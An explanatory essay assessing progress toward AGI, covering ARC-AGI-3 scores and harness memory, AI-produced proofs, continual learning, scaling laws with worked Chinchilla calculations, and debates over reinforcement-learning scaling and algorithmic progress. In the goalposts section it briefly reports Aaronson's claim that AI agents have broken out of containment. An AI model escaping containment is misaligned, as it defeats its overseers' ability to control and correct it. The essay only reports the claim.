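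Much of the trouble came from the harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after each move. This left Sol with its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories instead of cutting them off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

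GPT-6 Astra's two scores in September differ for the same reason. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that works much as OpenAI's did. Many outlets compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which admits it did so too, points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That 55-point rise had to come from the model, since the harness was the same. The other 37 points came from the change of harness. Memory made such a difference that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. The adapter's best run also cost about $7,000 less than the best run without it.

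The higher figure is legitimate, since the adapter contains no hints about the games and uses features available to any developer. Human players also remember why they made their last move, so 99.9% is arguably the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people, while 62.7% is better for comparing it with other models. The result matters for the missing-step objection because engineers traced at least one missing ability to a mundane cause and supplied it in a few weeks with ordinary software.

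ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. The foundation called this a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization". It also repeated its statement at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought his AGI forecast forward.

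Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, also thought the advance was genuine. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he is delighted that the model builds symbolic world models, which he had recommended for nearly a decade. But he expects many problems on open-ended tasks, and says nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or how the system works. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games. ARC Prize tries to guard against this by keeping its test games different from the public ones. Unless OpenAI got around that safeguard, Astra's result is strong evidence against the claim that these models can't adapt to anything new, though only for small worlds with fixed rules.

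### Original ideas

The sceptics' claim that no language model had ever produced a correct novel idea was already debatable in late 2025 and plainly false a year later. *ARC-AGI-3* cites a new result in quantum physics that Steve Hsu published around late 2025 with an automated system of reasoning models.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 mathematics problems. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns a family of functions closely tied to the prime numbers. The version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step, is 17.4 million lines long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) that somebody asked at dinner the night before whether an AI proof was still several years away.

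Three days after that proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from an n-by-n grid of numbers. The determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of n. The permanent has the same formula with all the minus signs changed to plus, and Valiant conjectured that no method with such slow growth exists for it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c. Since any fixed power n^k equals exp(k log n), the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, though it stays far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method needs. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

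A famous proof might still be a clever combination of known ideas, so it helps to look at how one works. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed. Suppose you have to colour the points of a network, and each link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find it easily by trying each colour at one point and following the links. Khot conjectured that if a few rules have to be broken, this is no longer true even of much worse colourings. Given enough colours, finding a colouring that obeys 1% of the rules is NP-hard, even when some colouring obeys 99% of them. A fast method for finding one would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

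Khot's conjecture matters because it has many consequences. One concerns the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method guarantees at least about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) says the same holds for a whole range of optimization problems.

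Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. At first she said the new proof read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". Much of it was unclear, and it named earlier results without explaining them. But she also said that it introduced a completely new and bizarre code. In this field, a code is a way of writing information with so much redundancy that a few spot checks can reveal mistakes, and proofs that a problem is hard to approximate often depend on finding the right code. When Aaronson wrote, hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs, though Lean had checked this one.

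Human researchers had also been making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result as rumours of the AI proof spread.

Moshkovitz's comment counts heavily against the late-2025 claim, because a new construction is a novel idea in any ordinary sense. It counts less clearly against Benson-Tilt's prediction that models wouldn't come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human ones. The strange code will qualify as one if other people start using it to prove their own results, but two months is too short to tell.

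In January, before any of this happened, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that solving a conjecture is much easier than "coming up with a breakthrough conjecture", and that it didn't matter how many Erdős problems a system solved (Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions). He wanted a new theory of physics, or a new genre of art as original as Picasso's. The proofs of 2026 don't meet this demand, because Khot, Valiant and Bernhard Riemann had already asked the questions, Riemann in 1859.

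In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), written months before the big proofs, the mathematician David Bessis gives a reason to think this matters. He quotes Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis says the theorem he considers his second best took only a few pages to prove once he had the preliminaries right. A system that can prove whatever it is given may still be poor at finding the definitions that make a proof short.

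Hassabis proposed testing for this kind of invention by asking a system to rediscover general relativity, but the test depends heavily on where the training data stops. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* gives the cut-off as 1911. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that started the theory, that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, and in 1911 he published a paper on how gravity bends light. A system trained on everything up to 1911 would therefore get the crucial question from Einstein and only have to answer it. The version with a 1901 cut-off, which asks for his 1905 theories, better tests whether a system can find the question itself.

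Either version would be hard to run fairly. There is far less text from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a system might fail only because it had too little to read. It could also pass because a few pages of later physics had slipped into its training text. Passing would be remarkable, but nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, so a system that failed could still do most of the work that scientists do.

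### Learning on the job

Continual learning appears on more of these lists than anything else. Correcting a chatbot may improve its next answer, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. If the chatbot seems to remember you, it does so by looking up notes in a separate database. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and relies on clues tattooed on his body.

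Training the model further on each day's experience, the seemingly obvious answer, damages what it learned before, because a network stores its knowledge across all its parameters and must adjust them to fit anything new. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they first noticed it in tiny networks over 35 years ago. The brain seems to avoid it by storing new memories quickly and fairly separately in the hippocampus, while the neocortex changes slowly.

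Developers can work around the problem by mixing old training data with the new, or by freezing the main model and training a small add-on, which works for modest updates but not for a large new skill. Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, gives a network some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. HOPE, a small model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but the tests didn't measure whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Sutton, by contrast, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas he already has. If he is right, the missing step can already be explained, but the big labs have mostly not adopted it.

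Patel argues that the labs' own spending shows how far models are from learning on the job. The labs pay a whole supply chain of companies to build environments in which models practice using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. He reasons that this is a waste of money if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. But a lab might expect on-the-job learning in three years and still pay for this training because it wants paying customers in the meantime.

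Patel's other argument is better. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work had recently involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thinks this reply overlooks that workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their job. Another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the next task is different again. He expects AI labs to release something they call continual learning in 2026, but thinks human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years.

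Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, had already replied to an earlier version of Patel's case in 2025, in his newsletter Interconnects. He calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argues that a model doesn't need to change its parameters if the software around it can supply everything relevant about a user's work, and that nobody has yet given models that much information. He reports an estimate that all his newsletter posts came to about 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would fit in the context window of some existing models. He expected better context management in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. The result wouldn't learn as people do, but he thinks it doesn't need to, just as an aircraft doesn't need to resemble a bird.

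The ARC-AGI-3 results are the best evidence so far on who is right, and they support Lambert's view. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to its parameters. It got better at learning the games because it could keep what it had worked out. The Next Web also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

But the designers meant people to finish each game in about 20 minutes, and a game's rules are easy to put into a few lines of notes. It is much harder to write down what a macrophage looks like on one laboratory's slides, and a job lasts for years. Other benchmarks from September show less progress. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Astra gained about 80 Elo points over its predecessor on long knowledge-work tasks, which means it would win about 61% of comparisons between the two under the usual Elo formula. It lost roughly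 as many points on a benchmark weighted by economic value, and did worse at reasoning over long texts, which Lambert's approach depends on.

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, had predicted that somebody would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Astra's success with saved reasoning and summaries is satisfying for finishing a long task, but it is only a start toward a model that gets noticeably better at its job over several months, as a good colleague would.

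### Robots and data

Robotics has changed less. Patel thinks the main obstacle is the learning system rather than the hardware, because a person with very little training can do useful work by operating an existing robot remotely. To train a robot to work on its own, companies have to collect examples of picking up dishes and folding laundry from a thousand different homes. The proofs and puzzle games of 2026 provide little evidence about robotics, because neither involves physical work. Whether slow progress in robotics delays AGI depends on the definition. Hassabis includes physical skill, but a system could do essentially all the cognitive work of a capable person without it.

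Sample efficiency now means two things, how much data a model needs in training and how much experience it then needs to learn a new task. Astra learned new games in fewer moves than most people, whereas AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, began by studying 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. But Astra had first trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which ARC Prize's scoring doesn't count. Comparing that training with one human life is a little unfair to the model, since evolution shaped people's brains before they learned anything. Even so, a person learns a specialised trade from a few years of examples, and it remains unclear whether a model could do the same in a field with very little written material.

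### Moving the goalposts

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) criticises people who keep revising their lists. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on two signs that it was time to panic: AI agents breaking out of containment, and AI solving major mathematical problems, perhaps even one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Problems. He says that both have now happened, but that people play a "neverending shell game", insisting that nobody ever doubted the latest achievement and promising to reconsider after the next one.

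Patel admits to moving the goalposts and defends doing so. If he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised. He also decided that his old definition of AGI, which the models of 2025 came close to meeting and in many ways surpassed, had been too narrow. His newer one is roughly a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He had a good reason to change the definition, because AI companies weren't earning the trillions of dollars he would expect if their models could do that much work.

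ARC Prize is a harder case, because it plans to keep replacing its test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, describes each version as a response to limitations revealed by progress on the previous one, and the foundation calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target". A test-maker who works this way will have a test that AI fails until nobody can think of a new one. But the foundation said in advance that beating ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI, and its co-founder changed his forecast when Astra did so well. Hassabis had also publicly demanded original theories nine months before the Unique Games proof, so he can't have invented that demand to explain the proof away.

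He changed his dates too. In January he told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away. By May, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he expected it around 2030 and thought 2029 possible. By October he was saying it was two to three years away. A sceptic who crosses items off the list without ever moving the date is playing Aaronson's shell game, because each item was supposed to be part of the reason for the date.

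The lists have also changed less than Aaronson's complaint suggests. Russell asked for systems that build on what they know instead of always learning from scratch, and Patel and Hassabis asked for much the same thing six or seven years later. An item that stays on the lists that long, while famous conjectures are settled, probably reflects a real difficulty.

Patel expects to revise his list again. By 2030, he expects the labs to have made significant progress on continual learning and to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but he also expects to be saying that AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z". His forecast should therefore allow time for these further abilities, and it seems to, since he expects AGI in the next decade or two.

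## Do scaling laws supply the missing step?

Many people who expect AGI soon reply that nothing is missing. A language model's error at predicting text falls by a predictable amount when developers train it with more compute and data. These people argue that the model's abilities improve as the error falls, because a network can only get better at predicting text by learning more about whatever the text describes. They conclude that developers can reach AGI by continuing to add compute and data, and that the unexplained step on the blackboard is just more of the steps before it.

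Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a strong form of this reply in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks the techniques used in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, pretraining, even though from a distance each technique can seem aimed at its own ability. If he is right, a list of missing abilities is a poor guide to the future, because developers didn't add most of the existing ones one at a time. For example, nobody at OpenAI wrote a component for translating French, which the models learned in pretraining along with many other abilities.

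### A path with dates on it

Benjamin Todd, who has written about AGI since 2014, made one of the fullest versions of this case in 2025. He named four drivers of progress: larger base models (the networks produced by pretraining), reinforcement learning that trains them to reason, more computing time for each question, and better software around the models for multi-step tasks.

Todd based his projection for the first driver on two trends. The compute behind leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms were roughly tripling what each operation could achieve each year. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 12 a year, or about 250,000 over five years (12⁵). Todd projected that by around 2028 somebody would have trained a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute, the same multiple that separated GPT-4 from GPT-2. The training run might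 cost $10 billion, which several companies could afford.

The second driver was meant to address a shortage of human text by using each model's correct solutions to train the next, which could then solve harder problems. In 2020 AI could do software tasks that take a person a few seconds, and by 2024 it could do tasks that take almost an hour. Todd projected that if the trend continued, AI would do projects lasting several weeks by 2028.

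He cautioned that AI might still get stuck on badly defined work that depends on a lot of context, and that the money and researchers needed for such growth would start to run short around 2030. He expected either AGI by about then or a marked slowdown.

This is a real answer to the complaint that nobody describes the path, because developers already knew how to do all four things on the list. But only the first is scaling in the original sense. Teaching models to reason with reinforcement learning had started to work about a year earlier, when many people thought progress had stalled, so even this unusually concrete case for continued progress depended on a recent change of method. And the claim that 300,000 times more effective compute would lead to several weeks of independent work extrapolates a trend. Whether that is good enough depends on how well anyone can predict error from compute,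 and ability from error.

### What the formula predicts

In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that simple equations related a language model's error to its size, its data and its compute. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022, and people call it the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it:

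L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss, the model's average error (−ln *p*) per token.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the results of several hundred training runs. The published values were A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, with E = 1.69.

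The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The parameter term is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.94.

If a developer uses ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, the two terms shrink to about 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so this improvement takes about a hundred times as much compute. The typical probability that the model gives to the true next token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%.

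The avoidable part of the error, everything above E, has halved from about 0.25 to 0.12, and another hundredfold increase would halve it again. The law therefore predicts diminishing returns, so pointing to them doesn't show that the law has failed.

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, refitted the formula to data they recovered from the original paper's charts and got about 1.82 for E and about 0.37 for the data exponent. With their constants, the two losses in the example are about 1.97 and 1.89. The two fits describe nearly the same experiments, yet their estimates of E differ by 0.13, which is about as much as the hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss under the original constants. So the law is good for predicting the next model's loss but much worse for estimating how much further the loss can fall.

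### From error to ability

The formula also has no term for what a model can do. A developer can use it to predict that the next model will have a loss of 1.81, but not whether that model will be able to plan a week's work.

But loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in 10,000 can be predicted only by following a difficult argument. If a model raises the probability it assigns to those tokens from 1% to 50%, its average loss falls by ln 50 divided by 10,000, or about 0.0004. This huge gain in reasoning would barely change the loss, and learning how people format their code could lower it much more.

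OpenAI's own figures show how hard it is to translate loss into abilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki gives GPT-3.5 a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a fixed sample of text. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the true next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. In a post quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

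Sceptics have done no better at this. In 2022 Yann LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within a year, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this.

Researchers have tried to measure how a model's error relates to its abilities. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, and its predictions were good for most of the exercises. But it left out the 15 hardest, and someone forecasting AGI mostly wants to know about the hardest ones.

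In 2024, Meta forecast its Llama 3 model's score on a set of school science questions in two steps. It first predicted, from compute, how much probability the model would give to the right answers, then used earlier models to convert that probability into a test score. The forecast extrapolated the trend over four orders of magnitude of compute and came out only slightly low. Like OpenAI's, it needed a test on which smaller models already scored something, so it wouldn't have helped with a skill they lacked entirely. Researchers disagree about whether such skills appear suddenly.

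In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues measure progress using benchmark scores instead of loss. Models get nearly everything right on most benchmarks within a few years, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. Their method therefore puts each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. An exam board can compare pupils who sat different papers in much the same way, provided some pupils sat both. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index makes it possible to draw one trend line through years of models and extend it.

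Epoch AI's summary of the work calls that projection a naive forecast. The best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which dates the change to April 2024. A straight line through the first two years would therefore have predicted only about half of the gain that followed. Companies now release models more often, which can make progress look faster than it is, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* prepared the data in four ways, one of them designed to remove that effect, and its main conclusions held in all four.

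In late 2026 the two leading labs published enough data for outsiders to compare loss and ability directly. Pachocki released OpenAI's losses in November, as part of a proposal that labs use loss to decide when to slow down. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists the figures model by model in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The ability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

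| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.248 | 174.6 |
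| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measured loss on its own text in its own units, so a loss of 0.25 at Anthropic can't be compared with 0.76 at OpenAI. Within each company, the models with much lower losses are much more able, which broadly supports Pachocki, but some individual comparisons don't fit. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, and it also beats GPT-4.5, whose loss is clearly lower. An unreleased Anthropic model from August had both a lower loss and a lower ability score than Opus 5.5.

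The main reason is that developers measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a loss tends to set a floor under a model's abilities but no ceiling. A floor is useful to an optimist because it means better pretraining is rarely wasted. But it doesn't supply the second link in the argument, because the largest gains of 2024 and 2025 came while OpenAI's loss hardly moved.

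### Did returns to scale fade?

Gary Marcus, who had predicted trouble for scaling since 2022, argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that it had arrived. He wrote that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever, like the trend of computer chips getting faster. He added that they measure how well a model predicts words, which isn't the same as comprehension. His main example was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk said it used 15 times the compute of Grok 2, yet when Marcus tried it, its output described an earthquake in Montana that had never happened, and it couldn't label the parts of a bicycle.

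Marcus expected the new reasoning models to help for a while, mostly in mathematics and coding, where computers can check large numbers of answers. He thought scale might be part of the solution, but that a trustworthy AI would probably need new ideas.

He was largely right about pretraining in the period he was describing. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4, in early 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Don't Worry About the Vase points out, and nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. But OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and larger tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some improvement if the company didn't correct for it.

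*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. From February 2026 it fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued.

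The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of test text, taken from its own code, is small. But Anthropic's loss, measured on different text, also fell faster, so an artefact would have to affect both companies in the same year. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, and then more than twice as fast, from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 that November.

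The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a better deflationary account in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president described the model that ended that failure as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed a problem, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and used computers it already had. This seems quite plausible to me. It would mean that 2026 was a year of catching up, and that nobody should expect a loss falling seven times as fast to become normal. The wall Marcus saw would also have been an engineering failure at one company rather than a limit of the method.

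The evidence on AI abilities counts against him more clearly. When he wrote, the best score on Epoch's index had been rising at nearly double its old rate for ten months. Although "pure scaling" had slowed, AI progress had not, because the labs had found something else to scale. His complaint about reliability has held up better, since GPT-6 Astra still had a hallucination rate of 51% on one knowledge test.

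### A millionfold for one more step

Ord's own argument is about that new thing, reinforcement learning. In November 2025 he tried to work out how much further it could go, and concluded that it could not go very far.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. When OpenAI let the model use 100 times as much compute to think about each problem, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute on reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% would require multiplying the compute by 100 twice, or 10,000 times as much. A later chart for o3 fits this, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000-fold.

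Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each such jump used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies had estimated that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more thinking, or three factors of ten. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, so matching the jump would take six factors of ten, a millionfold increase. Ord calls this an educated guess.

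Reinforcement learning is inefficient because the network may write many thousands of tokens before it receives a single signal of right or wrong, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction at every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

Developers could do this because they started with very little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once the two use the same amount, making it ten times larger raises the total from 2 to 11 times. In July 2025, xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord calculates that to get one more GPT-sized gain this way, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centres as big as the one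 that housed them, and use five years of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning, after which further gains would require large increases in total compute.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* made a similar prediction from different data. METR estimates how long the tasks that AI can do would take a person. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that this length had recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute.

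By December 2026 the slowdown wasn't visible in the published ability scores. From Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.1 in August, Anthropic's loss fell by only 0.002 while the ability score rose by 4.7 points, so most of that gain probably came from training after pretraining. But nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company used more compute or used the same amount more effectively. Ord's estimate applies only to the first case, because he measured the gain from adding compute without changing the method. His bleaker suggestion, that the labs might be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence, also assumed that pretraining had stalled, but it began to progress again a few months later.

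The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, found a pattern that fits Ord's argument fairly well. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time of its first reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's progress was roughly steady before and after its one speedup. The blogger suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speedups and reached Anthropic later. If so, a single change of method doubled the pace at each lab. There is no sign yet of another doubling, and no sign of the slowdown that Ord's arithmetic implies.

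### How much was scale and how much was ideas?

People who say scaling will lead to AGI usually mean that developers can get there without many new ideas. Whether past progress in AI supports them depends on how much of that progress came from scale.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper on models from 2012 to 2023, found that extra compute had contributed more than better algorithms. Its estimate of how fast algorithms improved was very uncertain. Better methods could have halved the compute needed for a given performance anywhere from every 2 months or so (a 64-fold gain each year) to every 22 months (about 1.5-fold). Todd used the central figure, about threefold a year.

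Using the ability index, Ho and colleagues got a higher figure for more recent models, about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach each level of ability. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post objected that the result rests largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. When an inefficient model is the first to reach some level, the next model to reach it with less compute makes algorithmic progress look faster than it was.

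By contrast, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of these and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold over six years, or only 1.9-fold a year.

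The same field can have improved by both 1.9 times a year and 60 times a year if an idea improves a large model's efficiency more than a small one's. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a factor of 10 of this gain. Other known innovations might explain another factor of 10 at most.

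They found most of the rest by training models at several sizes. Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes in a discussion of this work that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with model size. After accounting for this, the team could explain a gain of about 6,930 times, most of it from the switch to transformers.

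This makes it impossible to divide the credit cleanly between better designs and more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A certain design makes training 1.1 times more efficient with 10²⁰ operations, but 4 times more efficient with 10²⁵. If a lab adopts the design before moving from the smaller budget to the larger, the design seems to have contributed a factor of 1.1, but if it adds the compute first, the design seems to have contributed a factor of 4. The lab ends up with the same model either way. Similarly, Patel and Han say of their own results that many design changes were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down.

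Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress is also rather modest. The 2020 scaling laws had led developers to build models that were too large for their data. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives it a loss of about 1.99, against 1.94 for a model a quarter of the size trained with slightly more compute. Finding a better way to split the compute budget between model size and data was important, but it was tuning and hardly counts as a breakthrough. Filtering web pages hardly counts either, though the transformer probably does.

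According to 机器之心, Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in a December 2026 article that progress in algorithms had become the main source of growth in models' abilities, so total training compute was now a worse guide to ability than loss. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. That figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there replied that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

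Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than about five times as much. Todd's path, with compute growing fourfold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, would have allowed more than 100 times as much. Todd expected compute to grow faster than efficiency. The reverse seems to have happened at Anthropic, although OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's training run was its largest by far. His forecast of rapid progress was still good, but for a different reason from the one he emphasized most.

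A sceptic can use this to support the missing-step objection. A scaling law describes what happens when developers enlarge a fixed method, but Kaplan, who helped discover these laws, now attributes most of the recent growth in ability to changes in the method. The sceptic can conclude that the law can't explain how AI gets from here to AGI, and that the explanation has to include ideas nobody has had yet.

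But the same evidence makes those ideas look less mysterious. They have arrived steadily enough for people to express their effect as a yearly multiple, and most came without a theory of intelligence. Nobody in 2019 could have listed the improvements of the next six years, and they came anyway. If ideas matter more than raw compute, the shortage of money and electricity that Todd expected around 2030 also matters less. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations. But labs use much of their compute to find ideas, and he still calls it perhaps the most important resource because they need vast amounts for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

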